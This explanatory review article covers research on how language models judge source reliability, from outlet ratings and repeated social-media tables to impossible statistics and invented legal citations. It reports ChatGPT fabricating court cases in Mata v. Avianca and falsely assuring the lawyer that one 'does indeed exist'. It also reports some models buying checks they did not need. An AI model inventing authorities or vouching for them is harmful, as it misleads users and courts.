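A model can fail to give reliable outlets more weight because it can't identify them, or because it can identify them but doesn't use that information when it answers. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answer more for reliable outlets.

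The models' ratings of the outlets correlated with the reference scores at 0.41, so the ratings were somewhat informative but contained many mistakes. The size of the changes correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the reference scores. The models therefore followed their own ratings only partly, even when instructed to follow them.

The 0.46 figure may also be too high. The prompt stated the outlet's claim before asking for the rating, so an absurd claim could have led a model both to rate the outlet lower and to ignore the claim. Ratings and answers would then be correlated even if the rating did not influence the answer.

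*The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a subject from a reliable and an unreliable document, and told them which one to ignore. In one comparison, the unreliable document still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries, 29% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four prompts, and each helped with something:

| What the prompt asked for | What improved | Cost |
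|---|---|---|
| Rate the outlet's reliability first | Source discernment | A longer answer |
| Treat the task as Bayesian updating, with reliability as the strength of the evidence | Source discernment | Lower truth discernment, and more correct answers abandoned |
| Decide first whether the original answer was correct | Correct defence | A longer answer |
| Think step by step | Two measures of judging claims | A longer answer |

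The Bayesian prompt did harm because it made models change their answers too much. It instructed them to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources without accounting for their initial confidence, as Bayes' rule also requires.

Asking for a rating first is cheap and seems worth doing, but the resulting correlation of 0.09 is still close to zero.

### Were the models just discounting hearsay?

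In Learn2Discern, the model has only the user's word that an outlet gave a figure. The user could have made this up, so a sensible model might give the outlet's reputation less weight.

This can't explain the whole result. Models changed their answers in about half of the trials, so they were not simply dismissing the claims. Jhang found that models discount hearsay, but a model that applied the same discount to every outlet would still shift its answers more in response to more reliable outlets.

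Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection with 2,000 questions each for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. They told the models either that they had searched the web and verified what the outlet said, or that a search had returned the outlet's statement. For GPT-4.1 mini, source discernment was 0.03 with the original wording, 0.04 with the verified claim and 0.03 with the search result. For GPT-5 mini, it was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00. None of these differs reliably from zero, and the margins of error rule out any value much above 0.08.

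So the wording of the attribution was not the cause, at least for these two small models. But the models still received only a sentence, whereas a real search result also has a web address, a headline and surrounding text, any of which might help a model recognize the kind of outlet.

### A consistent ranking of invented sources

Models look much more discerning when the choice is between different kinds of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair about a fictional person, building or event. The tables in a pair disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge of them.

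The sources were invented too. They included government agencies such as a "Civil Registry" of a made-up place, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the source labels:

source preference = P(answer A with sources shown) − P(answer A without sources)

The models mostly ranked the government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both the government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All of them preferred a table with any source to one labelled "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, which fits the influence of popularity in Learn2Discern.

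A model can produce this consistent ranking and still be almost unable to tell reliable real outlets from unreliable ones. A label such as "Civil Registry" identifies the type of source, so a simple rule that institutions are more reliable than strangers is enough to produce the ranking. That rule can't separate the 132 sources in Learn2Discern, because all of them were news outlets. To separate them, a model needs to remember each outlet's reputation.

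The tasks also differ in how easily they reveal a preference. Schuster and colleagues showed the model two sources side by side and made it choose between equally plausible answers, so even a slight preference for one source could determine its choice. In Learn2Discern, a model sees one outlet at a time and has its own answer, which it may favor too strongly for any outlet to change.

Whether the ranking is good depends on the question. A civil registry is an excellent source for a date of birth, but a government agency may be a poor source on its own failures. Schuster and colleagues do not say which ranking models should have.

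The source a model says it trusts does not always predict what it will do. The researchers asked models directly about their preferences in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

### Saying it twice

Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues pitted a government source against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways:

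| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media version in both cases with two tables, but they still preferred the government version when one table was credited to two users.

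The models were therefore responding to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. A second copy of the first user's table adds no evidence, yet the models gave it almost the same weight as a second user's table. They gave far less weight to two users who shared one table than to two users with separate tables, although two people supported the claim in both cases.

This is a serious weakness for a model that reads search results, which often contain copies of the same report. Telling models to assess each source's credibility and not be swayed by repetition alone reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training, worked better on the one small model the researchers tested.

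The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Most chose one of the two values even when "Can't be answered" was an option, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct. A newer model that could reason before answering might notice that two tables were identical.

### When the source outweighs the content

A document's source can also affect whether a model chooses to use it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories or papers that said the same thing but came from different outlets or journals. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently favoured certain sources, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones.

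Some of the preferences were sensible, because they depended on a journal's field and not only on its prestige. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

Others were arbitrary. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Models also treated an outlet that was "*K* years old" differently from one "established in year *Y*", even though the two descriptions gave the same information.

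Khan and colleagues tested whether these preferences could outweigh the content, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. A model was given an article of each kind and had to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the choices. Models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

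This experiment shows that the preferences are strong, but not whether they are justified. The researchers did not score the articles for accuracy. An outlet's record can be a good reason to choose its article, but a preference for its politics would be much harder to defend, and the experiment can't show which of these explains the choices.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared a model's preferences with professional ratings. They showed screenshots of the same articles under eight newspaper names to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, and asked whether each was a "credible, trustworthy news source". The model's log-odds of answering yes instead of no were 6.32 for *The New York Times* (a probability of 99.8%) and −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (1%). Its ordering of the eight newspapers had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site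 that assesses news outlets.

That is much higher than the 0.41 in Learn2Discern, but with only eight outlets, the margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The outlets were also famous, half chosen for high credibility and half for low. A model can correctly rate the *Enquirer* as less reliable than Reuters and still have little information about most of the 132 outlets in Learn2Discern. Even among the eight, the tested model made mistakes, giving the *Daily Mail* an 81% chance of being credible although professionals rated its credibility low.

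Liao and Cao also found that a newspaper's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as signs of good or bad sourcing in the article. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the question asked whether the *source* was credible, so the name was bound to matter. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a fairer test.

### Source preferences in newer models

Strong preferences persist in more recent models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating their order so that each appeared in every position.

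Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, and ten preferred Booking.com. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

These preferences often led to worse choices. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, and the model picked exactly one of them. The median rates at which models picked the worse result were:

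| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Part of the gap might reflect real differences in quality, because results from different sites can differ in ways that a list of requirements misses. But the site's name also had its own effect. When Song and colleagues put new source labels on the same results, models chose a result more often if its label named a preferred site.

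When a listing leaves out information, it is reasonable for a model to rely somewhat on the site's name, because the site's reputation is evidence about what is missing. Models relied less on the source when given the missing information, as we would expect if they had been using the name to fill gaps. However, the experiment tested which items models select, not which factual claims they believe. It shows that sources still strongly influence newer models, but not that these models have become better at judging reliability.

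### Learning from a track record

A model doesn't have to remember a source's reputation if the context contains evidence about it. The simplest evidence is a statement such as "This source has been correct on 80% of previous questions." *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. Credible outside sources swayed them far more than the user's opinion did, and an answer presented as the official result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive.

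Other experiments found large differences between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. When the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model gave in to it rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed low- and high-reliability sources about equally often.

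The Gemma model responded most to the number, but that doesn't mean it reasoned best. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, that probability should fall only to about 92%, so the model should keep its answer. A model that hardly responds to a source may be ignoring the source's reliability, or it may have started with enough confidence to justify keeping its answer.

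Sources with very low reliability give a clearer test. If a source picks among four options and is right 25% of the time, its choice carries no information. If it is never right, a model should treat the option it picks as *less* likely. Yet in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. They also moved further for a source that was right 1% of the time than for one that was right 5% of the time. Perhaps seeing an answer mentioned makes a model more likely to give it, whatever the prompt says about the source.

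Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed models a full record instead of a single percentage. In a fictional village, two men named Oren and Teo forecast the river level each week. A log of 20 weeks showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were to be true when one man or the other endorsed them. The table shows how many points more they gave a claim from the better forecaster:

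| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes of village events | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the better forecaster's record gives a cautious accuracy estimate of 19/22, or 86%. The same method gives 50% for the other forecaster. If both river levels were equally likely beforehand, the ratings should differ by about 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to that difference, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record only about half the weight they should have.

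It is less clear how much a forecaster's record on the river should count on other subjects. One of the natural explanations was that goat pens were causing a summer fever. Skill at forecasting a river is at best weak evidence of skill at explaining disease, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on natural explanations as on the river. Most models seem to have treated him as generally trustworthy on natural matters. They gave him almost no extra credit when he blamed spirits, partly because they already rated those claims close to zero.

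Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. His record was the same in both versions, but every model trusted him less about natural causes when he said a river spirit told him the answers than when he said he used a marked post in the water.

Models can also learn through training to rely on a track record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trained models to judge from past exchanges which of several AI peers was reliable, and to use that judgement on a new question. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reversed the history, which shows that the models were using it. The drop also shows how much damage a false history can do, and a history that a user types into a prompt is as unverified as any citation.

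### From judging a source to deciding whether to check it

Recent models generally notice when a record should change their behaviour, but they don't always choose the right response. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated tasks with imperfect partners. In each task, a model decided three times in a row whether to rely on the partner's work, check it, help or take over. The prompts stated the costs and how the partner's performance could change, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage.

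GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 tasks. The other six models did so in 57% to 82% of them.

In a separate test with 36 pairs of histories, the researchers changed the evidence about a partner and checked whether a model changed its decision. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their decisions in every pair, but Sonnet 5 made the best choice in both halves of only 86% of the pairs. In one pair, it responded to the evidence in the right direction but was too cautious both times. It bought a moderately protective contract after the partner had succeeded, when the basic one would have been enough, and a fully guaranteed contract after the partner had failed, when the moderate one would have been enough.

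Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 of the tasks, the best choice was not to buy a test, but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Often the result could not have improved any later decision. In another task, testing a doubtful source cost 0.30 and had an expected benefit of only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought the test.

The time and expense of checking a real citation are rarely known so exactly, and Chu and Huang supplied rules that a model would normally have to work out. But a check is still worthwhile only if its result could change what the model says or does enough to justify that time and expense.

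## Why do models accept impossible statistics?

A model can sometimes find a problem in a source without looking anything up, because the source's own numbers can't all be right. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models use this kind of evidence. Six models nearly always spotted an impossibly precise figure when they reviewed it alone. But when they had to weigh several sources, they often counted impossible figures in a source's favor.

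### The workplace thread

Each test is an invented thread from a workplace messaging app. In one scenario, staff at an investment firm discuss what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner offers a gut feeling, a colleague passes on one figure from a bank and another from a customer of the company, and an analyst reports a calculation. The partner then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The other two scenarios, about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease, have the same four roles.

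The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

| Presentation | What the analyst says about the 75% figure |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It came from "my churn model" |
| Sound method, no statistics | The model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a tiny p-value |
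| Unsuitable method, no statistics | Technical jargon that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon, with a measure of how well the model fits |

They measured the analyst's influence with a *source preference index* (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the AI model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. An estimate of 46% gives an SPI of 0, an estimate of 75% gives 1, and 60.5% gives 0.5. The main results come from threads like this one, in which nobody agrees with the analyst.

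### Why the interval is impossible

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a percentage, its width depends mainly on the size of the sample. With 2,400 customers and a retention rate of 75%, the standard error is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the analyst would have needed about eight million customers to get an interval that narrow.

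The flaws in the other scenarios are harder to see. The advertising analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions and reported a p-value of 0.00003. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect.) There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with every possible one can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

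But the analyst never says that the groups were equal or that this was the test. The message also gives a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.3 for the return on each dollar. By the usual approximation, that interval implies a p-value even smaller than 0.00003 for a test against a return of 1. So a model that accepted this figure did not necessarily make a mistake.

In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between predictions and data. Pradhan and Goley calculate that noise in wastewater and clinical measurements limits such a correlation to about 0.75, and they put the highest published values at about 0.87. Only a specialist would know why 0.97 is suspicious.

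### Caught alone, credited in company

To test detection, the researchers told each model that it was a statistical reviewer, showed it only the analyst's message and asked for any statistical issues. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted a success only if the reply named the specific flaw. The models did this for 95% to 100% of the impossible intervals. Five of them caught the correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT 5.4 caught it in only 20%. No model caught the advertising p-value more than 23% of the time.

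When the researchers added statistics to a sound method in the threads, impossible statistics produced about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did, averaged over models and scenarios. Pradhan and Goley argue that the figure should be zero, because an impossible statistic should make a source no more credible than no statistics would.

An impossible statistic should arguably make a source less credible, since it suggests carelessness or invention. How much less depends on how often honest researchers make such mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which software called statcheck recalculated roughly 250,000 published p-values. About half of the papers contained at least one that didn't match its test result. An inconsistent number is therefore weak evidence that somebody made up a study.

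The models might have been drawn to a precise number whatever they thought of its source, so the researchers also asked which source each model would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the statistics were impossible, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. They chose the analyst 62% to 98% of the time when the message described the sound method without statistics, so the method accounted for most of the increase.

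The 74% average also combines scenarios with very different results. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the customer retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see. A share of 25% would mean equal weight. The figures include threads in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

| Model | Sound method, no statistics | With valid interval | With impossible interval |
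|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT 5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit, as Pradhan and Goley recommend. Opus also named the analyst the most credible source only 52% of the time with the impossible interval, down from 94% with no statistics. The other three models gave the impossible interval half to two-thirds of the credit they gave a valid one.

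In the advertising and disease scenarios, every model gave the analyst at least as much influence when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid. The advertising result shows little about whether models act on flaws they can detect, since they rarely found that flaw even when reviewing the statistics alone. The disease scenario is better evidence because five models usually identified the correlation as too high in a review, yet all five gave the analyst more influence when it was 0.97 than when it was a realistic 0.71.

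There were only three scenarios, each with one flaw, so we can't tell which kinds of error models will discount. The analyst also had an advantage as the only person in the threads to describe a method in any detail. A model might react differently to a bad statistic if another source described equally careful work.

### Noticing the flaw and trusting the source anyway

Five of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. In the retention scenario, 12% to 29% of these reasoning traces included doubts about the impossible interval. In the other two scenarios, only 0.6% to 6.3% included doubts about the statistic.

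Models often endorsed the analyst even after raising a doubt. They did so in 48% to 77% of the retention traces that questioned the interval, and in 75% to 96% of such traces in the other scenarios, except for OLMo in the disease scenario (32%). In one trace, Opus described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow", then called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it exactly.

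The percentages are rough because another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the traces, and its labels for doubt agreed only moderately with a human's. In a sample of 100 traces, the human found doubt in 24 and Haiku in 21, but both found it in only 13.

Endorsing the analyst wasn't always a mistake. A model could reasonably ignore the interval and still prefer 2,400 customer records to a partner's gut feeling. One trace is harder to excuse, because Opus identified overfitting (fitting a statistical model too closely to its data) as a possible cause of the 0.97 correlation, then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

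The review and the thread differed in their requests as well as their number of sources. The review asked the model to look for errors, while the thread asked for an estimate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found a similar gap without any competing sources. They showed eight models 300 false statements, both alone and inside an ordinary task whose instructions discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they appeared alone and 10% when they were part of a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 99% and 68%. The request for an estimate may therefore explain some of what Pradhan and Goley found. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone would help separate the effect of the request from the effect of the number of sources.

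A model asked to review a longer document may still miss errors in it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review conference papers containing 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the numbers and figures. Checking one short message is much easier than reviewing a paper.

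Some newer models do use what they recognise about a source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one that had been right seven times out of eight and one that had been right four times out of eight. They then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no overall effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better record, and its choice reversed every time. This task required no statistical knowledge, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would discount an impossible interval.

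### What happens inside the models

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether a message describes a sound method. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the method, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the model may not use it.

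Pradhan and Goley built probes for two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They averaged the activations for each of two kinds of message, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and checked where new messages fell along it. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning the first scenario's vocabulary.

Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random message of one kind above a random message of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

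| What the probe had to distinguish in a thread | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method from unsuitable method | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid statistics from impossible ones | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The method probes still worked after the researchers controlled for message length or jargon. They conclude that the models detect the style of sound analysis across subjects, but not whether the numbers fit together.

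They also report that the models register valid numbers when they see a message alone, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88, and that this signal is "suppressed to chance" in a thread. This claim is too strong, because the scores for messages seen alone count a probe as successful even when it gets the answers backwards. In both models, for example, a probe trained on the disease scenario ranked every impossible retention interval on the wrong side. So even when the models saw messages alone, no single marker of validity worked in all three scenarios. And a probe trained and tested only on retention threads scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the model still registered something about the impossible interval in a thread, though perhaps only its unusual digits.

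A probe can also fail to transfer even when a general signal exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that some probes for truthfulness failed on kinds of data they weren't trained on, while a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well. Three scenarios are too few to rule out the same problem for statistics. The comparison between methods and numbers was also uneven, because the researchers replaced the whole description to make a method unsuitable but changed only two digits to make the disease correlation implausible.

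The researchers used *causal tracing*, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), to find out which information the models used. They ran a model on a thread normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. If restoring a layer brought back most of the estimate, that layer was carrying information the estimate depended on.

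In Qwen, the analyst's description mattered most in the earlier layers, and by about layer 50 of 64 its effect had moved to the point where the model writes its answer. The results were almost identical for valid and impossible statistics. The description had a large effect when the analyst was alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. OLMo showed a similar but weaker pattern in the one scenario traced. In a further analysis, Qwen's components collectively lowered the analyst's influence when the method was unsuitable but not when the numbers were impossible.

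The tracing covered only the first digit of an estimate that each model had to give immediately, so it is weak evidence of how a model reaches an answer after several paragraphs of reasoning.

### The effect of post-training

Developers give a model further training, called post-training, after it has learned to predict text. OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of this process, so Pradhan and Goley could test whether the problem grew or shrank. Each number below is a difference in SPI:

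| Stage of training | Sound method minus unsuitable method | Valid statistics minus impossible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| More reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning made OLMo better at rejecting unsuitable methods but hardly any better at rejecting impossible statistics. The last two differences in the right-hand column are reliably above zero, so it did improve slightly. The researchers didn't test the model before post-training, so the problem may have begun earlier.

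The researchers suggest that models have little reason to learn to check statistics, because published statistics are almost always consistent, while technical vocabulary is a useful sign of quality in published text. The statcheck result complicates this explanation but doesn't refute it, because a paper can contain dozens of p-values, so half of all papers can have an error even if nearly every figure is right. The researchers think that fixing the problem may require training models on examples with flawed premises.

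### Asking a model to check

The researchers also tried three additions to the prompt. A general request to evaluate the sources critically made almost no difference to impossible statistics. A second prompt told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. Each cell below gives the SPI for impossible statistics, then for valid ones:

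| Model | No addition | Told to verify | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

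Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism. This fits Sonnet, OLMo and GPT 5.4, whose trust in valid and impossible statistics fell by similar amounts when they were instructed to verify. Opus was an exception, as its trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics but only 0.05 for valid ones.

The checklist did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. A prompt counted as selective only if it lowered trust in impossible statistics and also raised trust in valid ones, which is a very strict test. But the checklist widened the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT 5.4 came closest to the ideal, as its trust in impossible statistics fell by almost half and its trust in valid ones barely changed.

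With the checklist, Sonnet gave much less weight to impossible statistics, but valid ones also lost about 40% of their influence. Qwen and OLMo gave more weight to both kinds. Perhaps a prompt about statistics made them rely more on the only source that had any.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with prompts about track records. Swapping the sources' records originally changed only 1% of choices in one Qwen model with 27 billion weights and 5% in another. When the prompt restated the relevant facts, the swap changed 26% and 14%. When it also organised those facts and added a rule for weighing evidence, the swap changed about 65% in both models. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded. These prompts stated each source's record outright, whereas a model using the checklist still had to work out that 2,400 customers can't produce an interval 0.06 points wide.

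## How should a model treat a case name it cannot find?

A model that can't find a court decision often has more reason for suspicion than one that can't find a scholarly paper. Lawyers usually cite a decision by its exact place in a published series, so anyone with a good database can check it. But many decisions never appear in such a series, and a failed search for one of those may mean very little.

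### Volume, reporter and page

The citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and to a 2019 decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. A *reporter* is a series of volumes that prints court decisions one after another, so nearly every page belongs to some decision, and an invented citation tends to land on a different case. Anyone who looks up the page can see which case is there, whereas a failed search for a paper turns up nothing.

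Databases of published US federal decisions are nearly complete. Suppose a model gives a case a 5% chance of being fabricated, then searches for it by both name and citation. If the search would find 99% of real decisions of that kind, finding nothing raises the chance of fabrication to 84%. If the search would find only 30% of them, the chance rises to 7%.

Database coverage varies a great deal. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, the database of the non-profit Free Law Project. But most US cases begin in state courts, and no single system collects their filings as PACER does for the federal courts. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has opinions on its website only from 1992 onwards, so a failed search there is no evidence against a case from 1985.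 Foreign decisions can be harder to find, a ruling from yesterday may not have reached the databases, and the public can't read a sealed one.

Citations also serve a different purpose in law than in scholarship. A scientific claim can be true even if the reference for it is made up, but courts decide cases partly by following *precedents*, earlier decisions on the same legal question, and a made-up precedent has no authority. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote, in a line Hicks quotes, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A statute or a real decision may still support the legal rule, but the lawyer has to find it.

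### *Mata v. Avianca*

Castel was ruling on the first prominent case of this kind. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT.

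*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reports that Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue the point, then asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases". These requests implied that such cases existed, and ChatGPT made some up.

Schwartz looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He later testified that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access. That could explain some missing cases, but *Varghese* had the *Federal Reporter* citation given above, so it should have been in any good law library.

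Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. In May 2023 he told the court that this assurance had misled him, but in June he said that it had confirmed his suspicions. Either way, the answer was no evidence that the case existed, because a chatbot that says real and invented cases alike exist gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

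When the court demanded copies of the decisions, Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They contained errors that a careful reader could catch without a database. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* dates United's bankruptcy filing to 1992, about ten years too early.

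The best evidence came from the Eleventh Circuit's clerk, who confirmed that the Varghese decision was not authentic. No party called Varghese had appeared in that court since its electronic filing system began in 2010.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca's lawyers first questioned the cases.

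### What the database of court incidents counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists 2,334 decisions. In most of them, a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and in a few the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The total is not a count of invented precedents, because one decision can involve many fabrications and some involve no invented case. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. In an entry with no invented case, a Brazilian court fined a lawyer over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

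The database also can't include fabrications that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention. Most entries involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

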